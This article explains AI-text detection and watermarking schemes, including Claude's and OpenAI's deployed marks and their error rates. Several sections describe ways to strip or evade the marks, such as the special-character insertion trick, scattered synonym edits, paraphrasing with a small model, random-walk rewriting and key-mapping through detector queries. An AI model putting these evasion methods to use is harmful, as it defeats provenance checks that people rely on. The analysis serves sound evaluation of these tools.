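| Machine-written essays | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 89.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 62.0% | 94.2% | 99.4% |
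| 1 in 500 | 13.8% | 61.6% | 94.1% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth increases a flag's reliability far more than any improvement in detection could. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would increase that reliability only from 62% to 67%. Pangram's designers therefore have good reason to accept more missed texts in exchange for fewer false accusations.

Real base rates can be high. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one of the five essays from 56% of applicants, although the programme had banned AI. In the two previous cycles, applicants with at least one flagged essay had an average of 2.3. If that average held in 2025, about a quarter of the essays were machine-written, and even a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would be correct in about 96% of its flags. A much smaller share of its flags would be correct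 in a supervised exam, where hardly anyone can use a chatbot.

A second detector is of limited help because detectors often make the same mistakes, as the seven did on the TOEFL essays. If their errors were independent, two detectors that each had a false positive rate of 1% would both wrongly flag only one human essay in 10,000. Detectors also disagree about which texts are machine-written. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero did not flag 108 of 500 news articles that Pangram had flagged, and nobody knew for certain who had written them.

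An honest writer's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay checked. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent, compared with 0.4% at a rate of 0.01%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles a chatbot's will have that style in every essay. Most students would then never get a false flag, while a few would get several, and a teacher might mistake the repeated flags for proof.

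## Claude's text watermark and the methods behind it

Unlike trained classifiers, which still rely on a text's style, a watermark relies on a statistical pattern in the word choices. The company that runs the model uses a secret key to plant this pattern as the model writes. Readers can't see it, but anyone who holds the key can later test a text for it.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, using a version of a method Google already used for Gemini. That method and the two before it rely on the random draw that picks each token from the model's probabilities.

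### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed nudging the model towards a different, randomly chosen part of its vocabulary at every token:

1. Put the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking number that is always the same for that token.
2. Use this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
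3. Add a fixed amount, δ, to the raw score of every green token, then convert the scores into probabilities as usual.
4. Draw the next token, and repeat with new lists.

In the private version the hash also depends on a secret key, so only the key's holder can reconstruct the lists.

The boost affects word choice strongly when several words would fit, but hardly at all when only one does. With δ at 2, it multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 0.5 and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 0.88. But if "Obama" has a probability of 0.999 after "Barack", putting it on the red list and every alternative on the green list lowers its probability only to 0.993.

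To test a text, the detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. Someone who writes without the key will pick green tokens at a rate equal to the green share of the vocabulary, γ. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 30 / 7.1 = 4.2, and one with 110 has a z-score of 1.4. Chance produces a score above 4 about three times in 100,000 and a score above 1.4 about 8% of the time, so only the first text is good evidence of a watermark.

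Kirchenbauer and his co-authors tried this on 200-token continuations of news-like web text by a small open model, OPT-1.3B. With δ at 2, the average continuation had 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of 8.4. A threshold of 4 caught 98.4% of the continuations and flagged none of the human texts. With δ at 1, the same threshold caught only 76.7%.

A larger boost makes the mark stronger but also changes the model's probabilities more. In the example, the model writes "grey" 88% of the time in that context instead of half the time.

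### Aaronson's keyed random choice

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a way to avoid this distortion in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. Computers usually draw tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come from a formula. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson proposed computing these numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. If several tokens are equally likely, the model takes the one with the highest keyed number.

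When tokens have unequal probabilities, the method needs one more step, which he explained in an interview with Filan (2023). Each candidate token has a probability p from the model and a number r between 0 and 1 from the key. The model picks the token with the largest r^(1/p). The values of r in the table are invented.

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| overcast | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
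| windy | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

"Overcast" wins here. The values of r would be different after other words, and across many contexts "grey" would win exactly 70% of the time. This is because −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p. The word with the largest r^(1/p) has the shortest waiting time, and each word's chance of having the shortest is proportional to its rate, p.

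The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) for the tokens that appear in the text. If the writer didn't have the key, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token adds 1 on average. A watermarked token adds 1.5 on average if its probability was one half, and about 2.9 if its probability was a tenth. Suppose every token in a 200-token watermarked text was a choice between two equally likely options. The total would average 300, while text of the same length written without the key averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. A token that was certain adds 1 on average, the same as a human-written token, so it provides no evidence of a watermark.

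Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in a prototype Hendrik Kirchner built at OpenAI, but the required length depends heavily on the text. According to *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026), the proven length for Aaronson's original score grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples the number of tokens needed.

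OpenAI never deployed the scheme. Aaronson says in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that OpenAI's leaders mostly feared customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor that didn't use it.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, also preserves the model's probabilities on average, but it chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The model first draws eight candidates from its usual distribution, which can include the same word several times. The key and the last four tokens determine whether each word gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. Here are some invented values for a sentence about cold weather.

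| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the eight draws are "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "windy" and "damp" once each. In round 1, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0, and "grey" advances from a match against another "grey". The other two matches are ties broken at random, with "windy" beating the other "overcast" and "grey" beating "damp". In round 2, "grey" beats "overcast", while "windy" ties with the other "grey" and wins at random. In the final, "grey" beats "windy", so the model writes "grey".

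The three values for "grey" average 0.67. The detector averages the values for all the tokens in a text. Text written without the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average more. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per token, though each later round adds less.

A single round between two equally likely words, "grey" and "overcast", shows why the tournament favours neither overall. Two draws give one of each word half the time and two copies of the same word the other half. "Grey" wins 75% of the time if the key gives it the higher value, and 25% if the key gives "overcast" the higher value. If the values are equal, each word wins half the time. Over many contexts, the key gives each word the higher value equally often, so "grey" still appears 50% of the time.

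The watermark always favours the same word after a given context, though, so a repeated phrase would lead it to push the model the same way each time and could even trap the model in a loop. SynthID-Text therefore leaves a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already appeared as a context in the same response.

Before adopting the method, Google tested it on live Gemini traffic. It randomly sent equal numbers of requests to a watermarked model and the ordinary one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a separate test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

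Thumbs-up ratings measure prose quality only roughly, since most people probably rate an answer for its usefulness. Even so, the two tests together make a noticeable loss of quality unlikely. Dathathri and colleagues also found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in texts of the same length, especially at low temperatures.

### Why a writer's style no longer matters

Perplexity measures how predictable a text's words are, while a watermark score measures how well they match a key that the provider chose without reference to anything people write. In the green-list method, the word after "The food was very" has an even chance of being green, whether the writer chose "delicious" or "smoky". A TOEFL essay, an experimental novel, the Declaration of Independence and a person's exact imitation of Claude's style all have an expected z-score of zero.

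The provider can therefore choose the false positive rate by setting the threshold. *BiMark* (2025) explains that in the green-list method, the p-value of the test gives the false positive rate, while the model's entropy affects how many marked texts the detector misses. With a perplexity detector, the predictability of the text affects both false positives and misses.

Vanderbilt University estimated 750 false flags among 75,000 papers. If humans had written all of those papers, a green-list test with a threshold of 4 would flag about two, and a threshold of 5 would most likely flag none. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lowered the detection rate only from 98.4% to 97.8%.

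These calculations treat each token as a separate coin toss, and repeated phrases break that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time it follows "Barack". Suppose 60 of the 200 tokens in a repetitive human text are "Obama" after "Barack", and half of the other 140 are green. The green count is then 130, the z-score is 4.2, and the detector wrongly flags the text.

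Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, which reduces the z-score in this example to about 0.1. They also suggest basing the lists on more than one previous token, because longer sequences recur less often.

Neither remedy helps with stock text that many documents share. If a standard contract happened to match the key closely, the detector would flag every copy of it. Such a match would be rare for any one contract, but a lawyer who used that contract often could be flagged many times because of a single coincidence.

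### Predictable text is missed instead

Formulaic writing still causes errors, but here the detector can miss machine-written text rather than wrongly flag human text. The watermark depends on the choice between plausible next words, so it can't be added where only one word is plausible.

The green-list paper shows two typical failures to detect its watermark. In one, the model continued a log of ice hockey results full of dates and times, where the fixed format left few choices for each word, and the z-score was 2.4. In the other, the model continued an Australian sports report by reproducing the original article almost word for word, and the z-score was −1.1. Perplexity detectors wrongly flag the same kinds of text, templated and memorised, when people write them. With a threshold of 4, all the missed texts were in the lowest-entropy quarter of the sample.

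This kind of error is much better for honest writers, since nobody accuses them. But it also means detection is weakest in the genres with the most fixed wording, which is a problem for a school that wants to know whether a chatbot wrote a lab report.

Temperature also affects watermark detection in the opposite way to perplexity detection. The table uses the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a one-round tournament. The last column gives how many tokens watermarked text would need to reach an average z-score of 4 if every choice were like this one.

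| Setting | Perplexity under the unscaled model | Average watermark value (0.5 without the key) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.4 | 0.500 | No length is enough |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.543 | About 2,200 |
| Temperature 1 | 2.2 | 0.615 | About 300 |
| Temperature 2 | 3.0 | 0.652 | About 170 |

More rounds would reduce these lengths, but the order would stay the same. Text sampled at a low temperature is the easiest for a perplexity detector to catch and the hardest for a watermark detector. Instruction tuning has a similar effect because it makes text more predictable, which helps a perplexity detector but leaves the watermark fewer choices. Dathathri and colleagues add that the next token also tends to be more predictable in larger models.

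### Claude's version

Anthropic announced the watermark on 11 August 2026, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, and explained it three days later in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The company added the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act but applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. The watermark adds no hidden characters and contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the technical settings, such as how many previous tokens it combines with the key.

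Claude models released on or after 2 August have the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has since added it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* currently lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermark applies in the Claude apps and in the service other companies use to build products.

Anthropic warns that text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not carry the watermark reliably if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. It doesn't explain why. Lowering any of these settings leaves the model fewer choices, which could weaken the mark, but there may also be a technical cause specific to those models.

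As of December, the detector is in private preview, although Aaronson expected in August that anyone would be able to check a text for the mark. Regulators, police, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that have to check their own output. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people still can't run the test. A university might get access while a student it accuses can't repeat the check.

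There are security reasons for restricting a detector. Each answer reveals something about the key, and with enough queries an attacker could work out which words it favours. By Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula, mapping every list of a green-list mark that uses one previous token and a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 2.5 billion tokens, though a partial map would take fewer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports watermarking, notes that someone trying to remove the mark could simply use an open detector to check whether each attempt had worked.

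### What a detected mark means

A detected mark means that Claude probably processed the text. It doesn't establish who wrote it, because Claude can also leave a mark when it heavily edits or translates somebody else's work. A missing mark is not evidence of a human author either. The text may be too short or too predictable, or heavy editing may have removed the mark. Another company's model may also have written the text, since each provider has its own key.

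The watermark is much easier to detect in text Claude has translated than in text it has proofread. As a rough illustration with green-list numbers, suppose Claude proofreads a 1,000-token essay and changes 20 tokens, 16 of them to green ones. Half of the other 980 are green by chance, so the total is 506 green tokens and the z-score is 0.4, which is too low to detect the watermark. If Claude translates the essay instead, it chooses every word. Even if the meaning limits its choices so that only 65% of the tokens are green, the z-score is 9.5.

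Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press releases written by people could carry the watermark if Claude had only cleaned up, translated or formatted them. This is right for translation, but a light clean-up will often leave too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detectable. Detection depends on how much Claude changed and how long the text is.

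The watermark could therefore disadvantage some second-language writers again, for a different reason. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it would hand in a strongly marked text, although the argument is entirely her own. Another student could take his argument from Claude, write it up himself and hand in an unmarked text. The test would be correct about Claude's involvement in the wording both times, but a teacher who used it to judge authorship would wrongly suspect the first student and overlook the second student's use of Claude.

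Facts and code leave less room for a mark. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". In code, a different symbol may break the program, so the mark is generally sparser there, though comments can carry it. Aaronson thinks most code still has plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing, or write a + b instead of b + a. A reader of his blog replied that formatting tools standardise the spacing and that language models copy a project's existing naming habits. Neither offered measurements, so it remains unclear how much code detection needs.

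### An outside test without the key

An outsider can look for signs of a watermark by studying a model's choices. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, did this with Claude in September 2026, before having access to the detector. Desyatirikov asked the model to complete short sentences by writing out a long number and then one of four fruits: plums, limes, dates or kiwis. If the key depends on the preceding tokens, a given number should push the model towards the same fruit in every sentence.

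An established version of this test, in which the model copies a number from the prompt, detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1's output, although Anthropic lists that model as watermarked. Experiments on an open model showed one way this could happen. If the software counts the prompt as text already seen, SynthID-Text's rule about repeated contexts switches the watermark off in the text the test checks.

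Desyatirikov then showed the model the 40 digits with spaces between them and had it write them without spaces, which created a new context. The numbers differed only in the last digit. On Fable, the average share of one fruit varied by 57 percentage points from one number to another, compared with 7 on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, which Anthropic didn't yet list as marked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some numbers more often than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points in the same test, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of a watermark.

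The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 to its list. With identical prompts and no refusals, the variation on Sonnet 5 rose from 12 to 47 points, and the numbers shifted its choices towards the same fruits as Fable's. An ordinary preference for certain digits wouldn't appear in the same model within two months and match another model's pattern.

Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift. It is one of the six models with a warning about non-default settings, but the test used the defaults, so the warning doesn't explain the result. The mark may be too weak for this test to detect, or it may not have been active at that point in the text. Only Anthropic's detector could show whether a particular response carries the mark.

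### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

The best-known criticism is the technology blogger John Gruber's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026). Gruber objected in principle to letting anything other than the user's needs affect the words. In a follow-up, he also doubted that word choices could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. 404 Media similarly objected that synonyms are not always interchangeable, and quoted the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who wrote that Anthropic "declares words fungible".

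Aaronson replied that there is no original text for the watermark to damage, because before the model samples an answer there are only probabilities, spread over a vast number of possible answers of about equal quality. Daniel Jalkut made a related point in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, noting that the marking happens while the model selects its tokens and doesn't alter finished prose.

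Even without a watermark, Claude would have chosen between "grey" and "overcast" by chance, and SynthID-Text can keep each word's overall chance the same. Critics are right that the two words differ slightly in meaning, but their objection is stronger against the green-list method, which changes the probabilities.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports another reply, from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking AI content. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, after talks with the major providers. She concedes a little more than Aaronson does, perhaps because a short text needs a stronger mark to be detectable.

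Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures, so the published evidence comes mostly from Google's tests of Gemini and a smaller open model. Those tests rated answers one at a time or in pairs, so they couldn't measure variety across many answers. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that, in the configuration they tested, SynthID-Text makes a model's answers to the same prompt less varied. After the same few words, the key always favours the same candidates for the next word, and over 30 rounds it can almost decide between two equally likely words. The effect wouldn't be noticeable in a single answer, but someone who asks for 20 alternative slogans in separate requests might get more repetition.

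## OpenAI's textGrain: how far a watermark survives short and edited text

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it used one. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the watermark and a matching detector had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over releasing them, and some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it watermarked its text.

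BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI* quotes a statement in which OpenAI gave two further reasons. The watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but users could remove it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking the original model to put a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

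The special-character trick works because a watermark score usually depends on the preceding tokens as well as the token itself. Once the characters are removed, the preceding tokens are different, so the detector reconstructs the wrong random numbers. Ordinary editing has the same effect on a smaller scale.

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in response to the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would mark text for eligible users in the EU within weeks, and that developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for selected models, though it is off by default. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide.

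Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, which reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark but gives no information about the user. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

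### The entropy budget

In Aaronson's method, the key and the preceding tokens completely determine the next token. A model that reaches the same context twice therefore writes the same word both times. textGrain limits the key's influence to a fixed share of each token's entropy, the entropy budget, and leaves the rest to ordinary chance. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure, which runs at every token:

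1. Use the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary at random into blocks. Fill a table with random values, with one row per block and a fixed number of columns.
2. Spread the model's probabilities over the cells. Each row must add up to the model's probability for that block, and all columns must have the same total. Within these limits, favour the cells with high values as far as the budget allows.
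3. Pick one column with the key. Draw a block from that column and then a token from that block, using fresh random numbers.

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 0.5, each is its own block, and there are two columns. The budget might allow this table.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| overcast | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The model writes "grey" 70% of the time if the key picks column 1 and 30% of the time if it picks column 2. Over many contexts the key picks each column equally often, so the model still writes "grey" half the time. The average stays the same because the totals are fixed, so any probability added to "grey" in column 1 has to come out of column 2.

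The detector rebuilds the table and looks up the value for each token in the text. High and low values are equally common in text written without the key, but high values are more common in marked text. The detector then adds up the same kind of score as in Aaronson's method.

A 70/30 lean removes about 12% of the entropy of an even choice. The table shows how other leans would affect entropy and detection. The last column gives the text length at which a detector that only counts favoured words would catch 80% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, assuming every token is an even choice.

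| Lean | Entropy removed | Chance that two answers pick the same word | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | No length is enough |
| 70/30 | 12% | 58% | About 60 |
| 80/20 | 28% | 68% | About 25 |
| 90/10 | 53% | 82% | About 14 |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 7 |

Biasing word choice more strongly makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes repeated answers more alike, so someone who asks for 20 alternative slogans would want the bias kept small. In real text, most words are not choices between equally likely options, so detection needs far more tokens than it would if they were.

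### Short passages and predictable ones

OpenAI tested textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that on psychology text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. A watermark's signal grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the noise grows only with the square root of the length. If all passages were equally easy to mark, doubling the length should have raised detection from 80% to about 98%. The reported 95% is a little lower, probably because some passages leave the model much less choice of words than others.

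A false positive rate of 1% is too high for accusing anyone when few essays are machine-written, just as it is for a trained classifier. OpenAI could raise the threshold, but short passages contain little evidence, so the detector would miss more of the watermarked ones. The following rough estimate of how many more assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| False positive rate | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
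|---|---|---|
| 1% (reported) | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1% (estimated) | 53% | 81% |
| 0.01% (estimated) | 29% | 60% |

OpenAI says detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. *TextSeal2*, by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026), gives figures for a comparable case. They reimplemented textGrain, whose code is not public, and ran it on an open Qwen model with a budget of half of each token's entropy. The false positive rate was 0.1%.

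| Text | Length in tokens | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to everyday questions | 200 | 91% |
| Short Python programs | 256 | 46% |
| Solutions to competition mathematics problems | 2,048 | 38% |

The mathematics test also used speculative decoding, which saves time by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check. On the everyday questions, speculative decoding lowered textGrain's result by only about five percentage points, so the mathematical subject matter must explain most of the gap. Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks in *EntroBench* and likewise found that current methods tend to perform inconsistently as the predictability of the text changes.

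The Meta team detected 91% of everyday answers, compared with OpenAI's 80%, even though the Meta team used a stricter threshold. OpenAI's rate may be lower because its models write more predictable text than the Qwen model, or because it chose a smaller budget. OpenAI also says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures. When the Meta team tuned textGrain and SynthID-Text to give equally varied text, both detected 89% of the answers. Meta has its own watermark to promote, but it had no obvious reason to favour either of these two.

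### False positives with a single key

The mathematics behind a watermark usually guarantees its false positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for millions of texts. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider that drew one of the bad keys would flag human text at ten times that rate.

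Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks on 12 collections of unmarked text. They too had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report. At an advertised false-positive rate of 1%, textGrain flagged close to 1% of the texts on average, but some keys flagged more than twice as many. On the worst collection, 4.5% of textGrain's keys had a false-positive rate above 1.5%, compared with 14.7% of keys for the green-list method.

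The cause is wording that many documents share. In a green-list scheme that uses only the previous token, a key that happens to favour the common continuations of "the" raises the score of almost every English text. Dao and colleagues' version of textGrain uses the previous four tokens, and few four-token sequences are common enough to have that effect. The exceptions are texts that repeat long phrases, such as the licence notices and templates in computer code.

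The same study found a much larger error in a detector for SynthID-Text that sets its threshold from samples of human text. With a threshold tuned to flag 1% of web pages, the detector flagged over a third of unmarked Python code, on average across keys. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a version of this detector but can't confirm it. It would be unwise to trust any provider's threshold on a kind of text that wasn't used to set it.

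One remedy that needs no samples is to run the detector at an average false positive rate of 0.0025% over all keys. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise those keys alone would push the average above 0.0025%. This stricter setting barely reduced textGrain's detection of 1,000-token passages, which stayed at 99.9%, but it reduces detection of short passages much more. A provider can also test its own key on a large amount of human text of the kinds it expects to check.

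### Why small edits cost so much

In OpenAI's test, changing 25% of the words cut the detection rate to 17%. The Meta team found a similar drop when it replaced random words in the 200-token answers. It also had a small open model paraphrase the answers.

| Change to the text | textGrain detected |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 10% of words replaced | 63% |
| 20% of words replaced | 24% |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 5% |

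Detection falls faster than the text changes because each replaced token spoils several scores. Suppose each score depends on a token and the four before it. In the phrase "grey and cold all morning", replacing "grey" with "dull" spoils the scores of that word and the four after it. If an editor replaces a share e of the tokens at random, a score survives only if none of its five tokens is replaced, so the surviving share is (1 − e)⁵. That is 59% when 10% of tokens are replaced and 24% when 25% are.

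This illustration is not textGrain's specification. Dao and colleagues used four preceding tokens for textGrain, and the Meta team used three. OpenAI's deployed version may differ from both.

Where the edits fall matters as much as how many there are. In a 400-token text, replacing 40 scattered tokens spoils about 164 scores, while rewriting a single 40-token passage spoils only 44, because the damage extends just four tokens past the end of the passage. A student who swaps in scattered synonyms therefore weakens the watermark far more than one who replaces a paragraph of the same total length.

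A watermark that looks back fewer tokens survives editing better.

| Preceding tokens used | Scores left after 10% edits | Scores left after 25% edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 56% |
| 4 | 59% | 24% |
| 10 | 31% | 4% |

But a short look-back suffers from the problem with common phrases and also makes the watermark easier to learn and forge. When Dao and colleagues extended the look-back of Aaronson's method from one token to four, the share of bad keys on Wikipedia text fell from 13.8% to zero.

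A longer text can make up for lost scores, but it has to be much longer. Evidence grows with the square root of length, so a text that keeps 59% of its scores needs about 2.9 times the length to be equally detectable, and one that keeps 24% needs nearly 18 times. A 200-token passage with a quarter of its tokens replaced would have to grow to about 3,500 tokens, or about nine typed pages. The post *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* also concludes that robustness makes a watermark significantly less efficient.

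Actual detection is a little better than this arithmetic suggests. When each score depends on the three preceding tokens, as in the Meta team's setup, editing 10% of the tokens leaves 66% of the scores intact. If every answer had started with an equally strong mark, detection would have fallen from 91% to about 43%, but it fell only to 63%. Some answers evidently started far enough above the threshold to lose a third of their signal and still be detected.

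Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that heavy editing can hide textGrain's watermark in cases where Aaronson's would still be detectable. They consider texts of n tokens in which the share of tokens that keep the watermark shrinks as n^−0.2 and the model's chance of choosing a token other than its most likely one shrinks as n^−0.4. At 10,000 tokens, these are about 16% and 2.5%. As n grows, the best possible test for Aaronson's watermark becomes reliable, while no test of textGrain's scores does better than guessing. The cause is the fixed number of columns in the table rather than the small loss of entropy, since they also construct a watermark that removes just as little entropy and stays detectable under comparable conditions.

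The theorem is about a limit, though, and the difference may not matter for an essay. In the Meta test, a variant of Aaronson's method with some added randomness survived word replacement about as well as textGrain. It was detected 66% of the time after 10% of the words were changed.

### Paraphrases by people and by models

An older result looks much more hopeful. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase text that carried a green-list watermark. After strong paraphrasing, the detector still found the mark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. People who reword a text tend to keep names, fixed expressions and short runs of the original, and the scores inside those runs survive.

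This is consistent with the figures for textGrain, because the 2023 texts were longer and a green-list mark can be stronger, since it changes the model's probabilities. Eight hundred tokens is about 600 words, a reasonable length for an essay but longer than most emails, product reviews and social media posts.

Language models leave fewer fragments of the original text when they paraphrase it. The paraphrase that cut detection of textGrain to 5% cut detection of every watermark in the Meta test to 7% or less. In the earlier test with DIPPER, more than half of the green-list texts stayed detectable, but those texts were 300 tokens long and the threshold was ten times less strict.

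Some researchers therefore mark whole sentences instead of words. A second model represents each sentence's meaning in numbers, and the first model keeps generating sentences until one falls in a region the key has selected. A paraphrase with the same meaning should fall in or near the same region, but a paraphraser can also split, merge or reorder sentences. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) compares four such schemes. DIPPER defeated the most resistant one on 18.7% of documents. An attack designed against sentence-level marks, with no access to the detector or the model, defeated it on 32.6%. Word-level marks do much worse, but this is still a large share of documents to miss.

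### Can any watermark survive a determined attacker?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, argues that no watermark can survive every attack that preserves the text's quality. The attacker in their proof doesn't need the key or even have to know which watermark the text carries. The attack uses one tool to judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, and another to make small random changes, a reasonable share of which leave the quality intact.

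The attacker makes small changes to the text, one at a time, and undoes any that make the text worse. After enough steps, the result is practically a random choice from all the good answers that such changes can reach, whichever answer the attacker started with. The detector can't flag most of these answers, because it would then also wrongly flag most unmarked answers of the same quality. So the final text almost certainly passes as unmarked.

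The proof's most questionable assumption is that a series of small changes can turn any good answer into practically any other within a reasonable time. That seems plausible for a 500-word essay on a broad question. It is less plausible for a long proof or a working program, where most small changes break something and a weak judge may not notice. For other text, judging quality should be easier than writing well, so a weaker model could serve as the judge.

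The final text may also be good but make different points from the original. A student who only needs an essay might accept that, but someone who wants to pass on one particular machine-written analysis would have to reject every change of meaning. That leaves fewer acceptable answers to reach, so the proof applies less easily.

Cryptographers have nevertheless built watermarks with proofs of robustness. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, describe the goal as a mark that doesn't alter the model's output distribution and is hard to remove by editing, inserting or deleting tokens. These proofs are compatible with those in *Watermarks in the Sand* because they concern different attackers. A robustness proof covers an attacker who changes at most a certain share of the tokens, in a text with enough entropy to carry the mark. The attack in *Watermarks in the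 Sand* can change any share of the tokens and may eventually replace nearly all of them.

A provably robust watermark would therefore help against light editing, which is what most people do to a chatbot's text. It wouldn't stop someone who uses a second model to rewrite everything, which takes very little effort. The paraphraser in the Meta test was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

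### Open-weight models and forged marks

Anyone who wants unmarked text can also avoid the marked models and run a model with published weights on their own computer. The watermarks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all act when the software draws the next token, and whoever runs the model controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

A developer can instead build the mark into the model's weights. GaussMark, one of the methods Dao and colleagues tested, adds random noise to some of the weights and uses that noise as the key. The detector checks whether the text fits the direction in which the noise pushed the model. It found 99.4% of marked passages at an advertised false positive rate of 1%, but only 89.4% at the stricter threshold that protects against bad keys. Users can't easily switch such a mark off, but developers can't add it to copies of open models that people have already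 downloaded.

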